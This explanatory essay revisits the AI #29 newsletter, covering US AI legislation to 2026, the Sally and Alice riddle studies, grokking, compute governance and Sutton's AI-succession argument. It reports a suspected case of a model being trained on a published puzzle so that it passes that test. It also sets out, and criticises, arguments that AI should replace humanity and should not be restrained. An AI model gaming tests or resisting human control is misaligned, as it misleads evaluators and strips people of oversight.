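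The second forum, on 24 October, was about innovation. Its guests included Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the letter asking for a pause, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who a week earlier had published a manifesto that appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. On 1 November, one forum covered jobs and another covered high-impact uses such as lending and health care. On 8 November, one covered elections and another covered privacy and liability. The seventh forum, on 29 November, covered transparency and copyright, and the last two took place on 6 December.

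The format limited how much anyone could learn. The fourth forum had 16 guests and two hours, and Dominique Harrison, who had come to talk about AI in banking, said there wasn't time to raise her hand again. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued that some AI products, such as software that judges job applicants on video, may not work for anyone. At the seventh forum, the actors' union asked for a federal right to one's own voice and likeness, while the film studios' association wanted stronger free speech protections before it would support such a bill.

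Unions had 13 of the first 127 places. Miller judged the ninth forum, on national security, to be perhaps the least balanced of the series. Two civil-liberties groups and one union attended, alongside a group made up largely of technology and defence companies. Many of the companies asked the government to make "big bets" on AI. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, replied that the government would be betting billions of dollars of taxpayers' money.

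While the forums were going on, the four hosts introduced a modest bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023 (S. 3050). It would have set up a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in a system, and required reports on data sharing, AI regulation in finance and military uses of AI. It would not have required licences or set safety standards for models, and Congress never passed it.

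After the last forum, Rounds said that it was time for the committees to step in. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, had said in September that Congress could finish AI legislation within a year. Instead of legislation, the hosts produced a policy roadmap on 15 May 2024, eight months after the first forum. Their most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. On most other subjects, they encouraged the relevant committees to consider legislation. They also asked committees to define AGI, judge how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

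AI Now, Accountable Tech and other civil-society groups published a scathing "shadow report", which argued that the roadmap had put industry's wishes first and that the public needed enforceable rules. The hosts could reply that a bipartisan group of four has no power to write law for a dozen committees, and that they had promised from the start to leave legislation to those committees. But this was also the plan's weakness, because the committees had no deadline and no common bill. The Congress ended in January 2025 without a general law on AI.

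In 2025, Republican leaders in the next Congress tried to stop the states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Congress also passed a defence bill that month with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither law set safety rules for companies that build the most capable models.

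### The executive acts first

The most forceful federal action came from the White House on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their strongest models before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing", so participation is voluntary.

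Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. The models returned to the market on 1 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the framework was now "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) also calls it de facto licensing and adds that the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Conner has led the think tank's technology policy work, so the two opinions are not independent, but the inference is sound, because a company that has seen the government pull a competitor's product is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

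The result has the coercive power of the licensing plan that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, without its public rules or independent body.

Congress, meanwhile, had many AI bills but had held no floor votes on them. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) described two more proposals, Kennedy's bill and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and found no timetable for any of the three. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted 11 House AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached the floor.

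By 2026, the language used to describe AI risk had changed more than the law. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories called the risks from the most advanced systems "catastrophic and plausibly existential". They included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which is an AI safety organisation. The signatories asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

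By early December, three major proposals on the most capable AI models were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, which also houses NIST, and this is roughly a compromise between the two sides of the 2023 argument over a new agency. None would override stronger state laws.

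| Proposal | Who would test the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft, one Republican backer) | government evaluators inside the companies | models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | independent organisations | advanced models need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | independent organisations | the government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

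Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI development, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No proposal that senators discussed in September 2023 went nearly as far. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI progress.

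None of the three is law, and companies' promises still take the place of legislation. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that they set deadlines for it in December. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. The chief executives of the last five attended Schumer's first forum. The commitments are more specific than those of 2023, but they remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

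The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Schumer, who had spent two years as minority leader, now has a challenger for majority leader. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and a joint committee of both chambers. Senator John Hickenlooper, who had attended at least two of the forums, told both candidates in a letter released by his office (2026) that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He suggested a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control.

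Any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration and its "hands-off policy". That label fits the administration's attitude to new legislation, though not its decision to take two models off the market in June.

Hickok and Rotenberg call Schumer's closed forums a "consequential mistake" and want the next leader to hold public hearings. The closed forums did deny the public a chance to question the most powerful people in the industry. But it is much harder to blame the forums for the lack of an AI law, because Blumenthal and Hawley presented their plan at a public hearing the same week and were still asking for a vote three years later.

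## The newsletter's arguments about reasoning, regulation and extinction

Mowshowitz devoted one of the longer parts of AI #29 to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The answer is one, because the brothers share the same two sisters and Sally is one of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, treated wrong answers to puzzles like this as proof that the models were unreliable.

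Mowshowitz replied that GPT-4 got the riddle right, as many people had found when they tried it. The wrong answer being shared was four words long and showed no reasoning, and the same test produced the right answer when the prompt asked for steps. He added that people also give wrong answers if the wording is tricky enough, and compared Marcus to someone who finds a way to crash a plane and then despairs of safe flight. He conceded that Claude 2 and other models failed even when they wrote out their reasoning, mostly by multiplying siblings, and called this embarrassing. He promised to stop writing about such claims from Marcus.

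### Sally's sisters and Alice's brother

Marcus also suggested that OpenAI was patching errors as people posted them. A reader of AI #29 asked whether OpenAI really had staff scouring Twitter for bad answers. Another reader copied in a reply from Marcus, who said it did and that an inside source had told him so around the time of ChatGPT's release, but nobody in the thread confirmed this.

In other readers' trials, ChatGPT answered correctly when each brother had 100 sisters, but when each had 500, it wrongly answered that Sally had 500 too. GPT-4 failed an algebraic version, in which each brother has j−1 sisters and Sally therefore has j−2.

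These trials can't settle much, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random. If it gets a question right half the time, it will often be wrong one day and right the next without anyone having patched it. A more reliable test asks the same question dozens of times. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Alice in Wonderland* with a reversed version of the riddle, in which Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, since Alice is also his sister.

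The test used four pairs of small numbers and three styles of prompt, with at least 30 trials for each combination. GPT-4o averaged 64.9% and Claude 3 Opus 43.1%, while most models stayed below 20%. Accuracy varied widely with the numbers used. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was current when Marcus and Mowshowitz were arguing, was almost always right when Alice had one sister and four brothers, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Asking for careful thought did not remove this variation.

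Nearly every model did well when Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many girls the family had, which needs the same sum, so arithmetic was not the problem. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" also raised average scores on the original question.

Mowshowitz was therefore right that GPT-4 could solve this kind of riddle, and Marcus was right that it could not do so reliably, so they were mostly arguing about different claims.

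The study also bears on patching. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle, and answered three of the four versions correctly every time. It did far worse on a close variant that the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that Anthropic had trained it on something like the original, although a month is not long to do that. To see whether such training could produce this pattern, they retrained the small Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the puzzle. It went from near zero to near perfect on most versions, even with Alice renamed Bob, but still failed the new variant. These results don't show what OpenAI did in 2023, but they weaken Mowshowitz's reply. He had taken correct answers to reworded riddles as evidence against a patch, and a patched model can also answer some reworded versions correctly.

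*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) treats the Alice failures as a limit of the models' architecture, which is close to Marcus's own position. OpenAI's o1-preview produced results that are hard to reconcile with a strict limit. It solved the original puzzle almost every time, and did equally well on a much harder version about counting cousins, on which GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20%. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the main change was extra training to reason. The model was still not fully robust, since its success rate on a puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues was below 60% for one choice of number and above 80% for another.

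More capable models have gotten most of Marcus's specific examples right. In January 2020 he listed easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could later do most of them. He wrote 15 new ones for GPT-3, and GPT-4 could do most of those. In early 2025 he published mistakes made by the free version of ChatGPT, and a critic who put the same questions to o1 found that it made none of them.

His general complaint has held up better. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, where they kept inventing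 tricks. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

Memory seems to explain much of this. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. People fail riddles too, as Mowshowitz pointed out, although they fail in the opposite direction. The experiment's main weakness is that no model used extended reasoning and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation. The results are therefore a poor guide to models that reason at length by default, and none of the nine models tested was among the strongest by December 2026.

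### How a network moves from memory to a rule

In the same issue, Mowshowitz praised a paper on grokking, which examines how a network comes to rely on memory or on a rule. He gave no title in his comments, but his summary matches *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), who trained tiny networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Such a network first memorises its examples and only much later, with no new data, gets new sums right.

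Training minimises a total of two costs:

total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (parameter size)²

The second term, called weight decay, penalises large parameters, and α sets how heavily. Once the network has every training example right, it can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, but this normally requires larger parameters. Training therefore favours the internal mechanism, or circuit, that produces the most confidence for a given parameter size, a property Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

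A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit, which has learned the rule, needs nothing extra for a new example. At some critical amount of data the two are equally efficient, and above it the network eventually comes to rely on the general circuit. This happens late because the network learns the general circuit more slowly. In a simplified simulation, the researchers made the two circuits equally quick to learn, and the delay disappeared. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the network never switched to it.

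They made four predictions and tested each:

- **Efficiency.** Networks forced to memorise random answers needed larger parameters for the same confidence as the data grew. Networks that had learned the rule did not.
- **Ungrokking.** A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples. Accuracy on new sums did fall from 100% to almost zero, with a sharp drop around a particular dataset size.
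- **Weight decay.** The strength of the penalty should not change where that drop occurs, and it didn't.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, and one of them settled at 83% on new sums.

The evidence for ungrokking is the most persuasive, since the theory predicted a strange effect that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. They admit that the theory is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, and that it predicted only that semi-grokking was possible.

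The paper matters to the argument with Marcus because it shows that a network trained only to match examples can learn the rule behind them. Training a model to predict therefore doesn't limit it to memorising. But the paper can't be used to determine which circuit GPT-4 used on the question about Sally's sisters. Varma and colleagues expect a large language model to contain many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency, without the clean division into two groups that makes grokking so sudden.

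### Compute governance and the surveillance state

Compute governance means regulating AI through control over the chips and data centres needed to train it. Some opponents say that it could only work in a surveillance state. Mowshowitz addressed those who say this and also want AI to advance faster. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will at some point become dangerous enough that governments need to restrict who can train it, or believe that they do.
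2. By the opponents' own account, only a surveillance state could enforce the restriction.
3. Faster progress brings that point closer.

Mowshowitz therefore argued that anyone who believes the second claim and works for faster progress should explain what happens next. If they accept surveillance as necessary for survival, he wanted them to say so and argue for it. If they expect a free world where everyone has powerful AI, he wanted to hear how people would avoid using AI to build a surveillance state, and how everyone would survive. He would settle for "a story that makes any sense at all". He would not accept that a government's overreaction is the government's own fault, because policies have to work even when some opponents are foolish.

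The second premise, which his opponents hold, is the weakest. One commenter pointed out that even a ban on all computers would only require a state to notice chip factories and data centres and order them to stop. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 also took an export-control order rather than mass surveillance. The order worked because Anthropic obeys the law and does not release its models' parameters. If a small group with ordinary hardware could ever afford to train a dangerous model, enforcement would have to become much more intrusive, and the opponents would have a point.

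The same commenter also supplied the story that Mowshowitz had asked for, in which making an AI benevolent might be easier than making the Chinese Communist Party or an American president benevolent. If so, AI should be spread widely, because many people would want a benevolent one, and those systems would cooperate and form a coalition that would outgrow the selfish ones. A second commenter expected developers to solve AI accidents by default, and worried much more that states or capitalists would control obedient AI once they no longer needed ordinary people. On that view, restrictions on open models could backfire by protecting whoever already has power.

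This reply is coherent, but it assumes that alignment is fairly easy, which Mowshowitz denies, and that a large friendly coalition can stop a small hostile group before it does irreparable damage. In some areas, such as biological weapons, attack may be much easier than defence.

The fear of concentrated power has since become more accepted among people who worry about AI. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration", which arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. AI could remove that need. But he also thinks that a personal AI perfectly aligned with its owner would not save anyone, since competition would still push people aside. His argument supports the second commenter's fear but undermines the first commenter's remedy. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming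 obsolete?*, Duvenaud's own proposals include oversight, regulation and helping people to organise.

Mowshowitz also takes the problem seriously. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, he compared the dangers of one dominant AI power with those of many competing ones.

### Whether fear of extinction sped AI up

Mowshowitz also argued in AI #29 that people who, like him, worried about extinction from AI had sped up its development. He wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders included Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei respectively, all existed because of this concern. People who shared it did much of the work on RLHF, the training from human ratings that made chatbots usable. They also pushed the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computation. He thought that in 2023 nobody outside this group was close to GPT-4 except by copying.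 He concluded that without these people, funding would have been far smaller and models as good as GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have arrived years later.

Mowshowitz wrote that he no longer agreed with the usual reply, which is that others would soon have found the same methods because scaling was an obvious thing to try, RLHF had precursors, and the commercial potential was too great for everyone to miss. He had changed his mind because developers had to spend heavily for a long time before there was any obvious profit, and because he couldn't find the independent attempts that the reply implies.

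The history partly supports each side. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. That same year, Baidu researchers showed that errors fall predictably as training data grows, about two years before OpenAI's better-known paper on scaling. Neither discovery depended on fear of extinction. But Baidu did not build GPT-3, which suggests that knowing about scaling mattered less than being willing to bet a great deal of money on it. The lack of independent rivals in 2023 is weaker evidence than Mowshowitz thought, because once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, it made sense for everyone else to copy it. An acceleration of a year or two seems likely, but any much larger estimate is guesswork.

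Mowshowitz preferred a world with safety-conscious people prominent in all three laboratories to one where they had stayed quiet. He thought the situation was improving and did not conclude that the founders had made things worse.

Many people concerned about AI no longer see it that way. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. They object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments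 to pause.

The statement is about Anthropic's present conduct and doesn't show that its founding sped anything up. But it challenges the company's basic justification that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful people should be at the front. This is the same "others would have done it" reply, applied to the future. It becomes less convincing as Anthropic becomes one of the companies determining how fast AI advances.

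### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and later won the Turing Award for it. In his July 2023 talk "AI Succession", as quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he argued that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He had held such views for years, asking in 2015 whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

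He set out the reasoning most clearly in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people augmented by it. This is a forecast, and he accepts that some versions of it would be bad, so he needs a separate argument for welcoming it. He argues from "the point of view of the universe", in which dust formed stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but designed minds could understand and improve their own design, and he thinks people should be proud to create them. He also thinks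 people can choose whether to regard these minds as humanity's offspring or as strangers.

Patel accepted all four premises but not the attitude. He said kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He suggested treating AI as parents treat children, trying to give them good values without planning their lives. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach. He warned against a feeling of "entitlement" to control the future, and noted that most people already have little say over nuclear weapons or governments. But he agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

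That concession seriously weakens his case. Most people have not agreed to be replaced, and if their agreement matters, they are entitled to resist. His first premise is also too weak to support his conclusion. Countries have restricted some dangerous technologies without a common government, and even a delay of decades would matter to everyone alive today.

Mowshowitz didn't answer the argument in AI #29. He put the talk in his new column for "omnicidal maniacs" who want humanity to cease to exist in favour of AI, and relayed a claim that about 10% of AI researchers belonged there, though he said he knew of no formal survey. The label is unfair to Sutton, who doesn't propose to kill anyone and includes augmented humans among the possible successors. But Mowshowitz had a reason to be alarmed, because *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes Sutton as saying that biological extinction was "not the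 point", since human understanding could continue "without meat humans".

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal essay, recalls that Larry Page of Google held a view similar to Sutton's and had argued that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. The essay calls this a niche position with influential believers. Musk has said that his disagreement with Page was one reason he helped found OpenAI, so enthusiasm for succession may also have contributed to the acceleration.

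Sutton's recent statements connect succession with his opposition to regulation. In June 2025 he told an audience in Singapore that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He wanted to change AI's environment, rather than the AI itself, so that AI would benefit from cooperating. This is another possible answer to Mowshowitz's challenge about compute governance, but it doesn't address what would happen if an AI became powerful enough to gain more by not cooperating.

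That September, Sutton said in Shanghai that the fear of AI was exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Sutton now has a commercial interest of his own in Oak Lab, which he founded with a former student to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.
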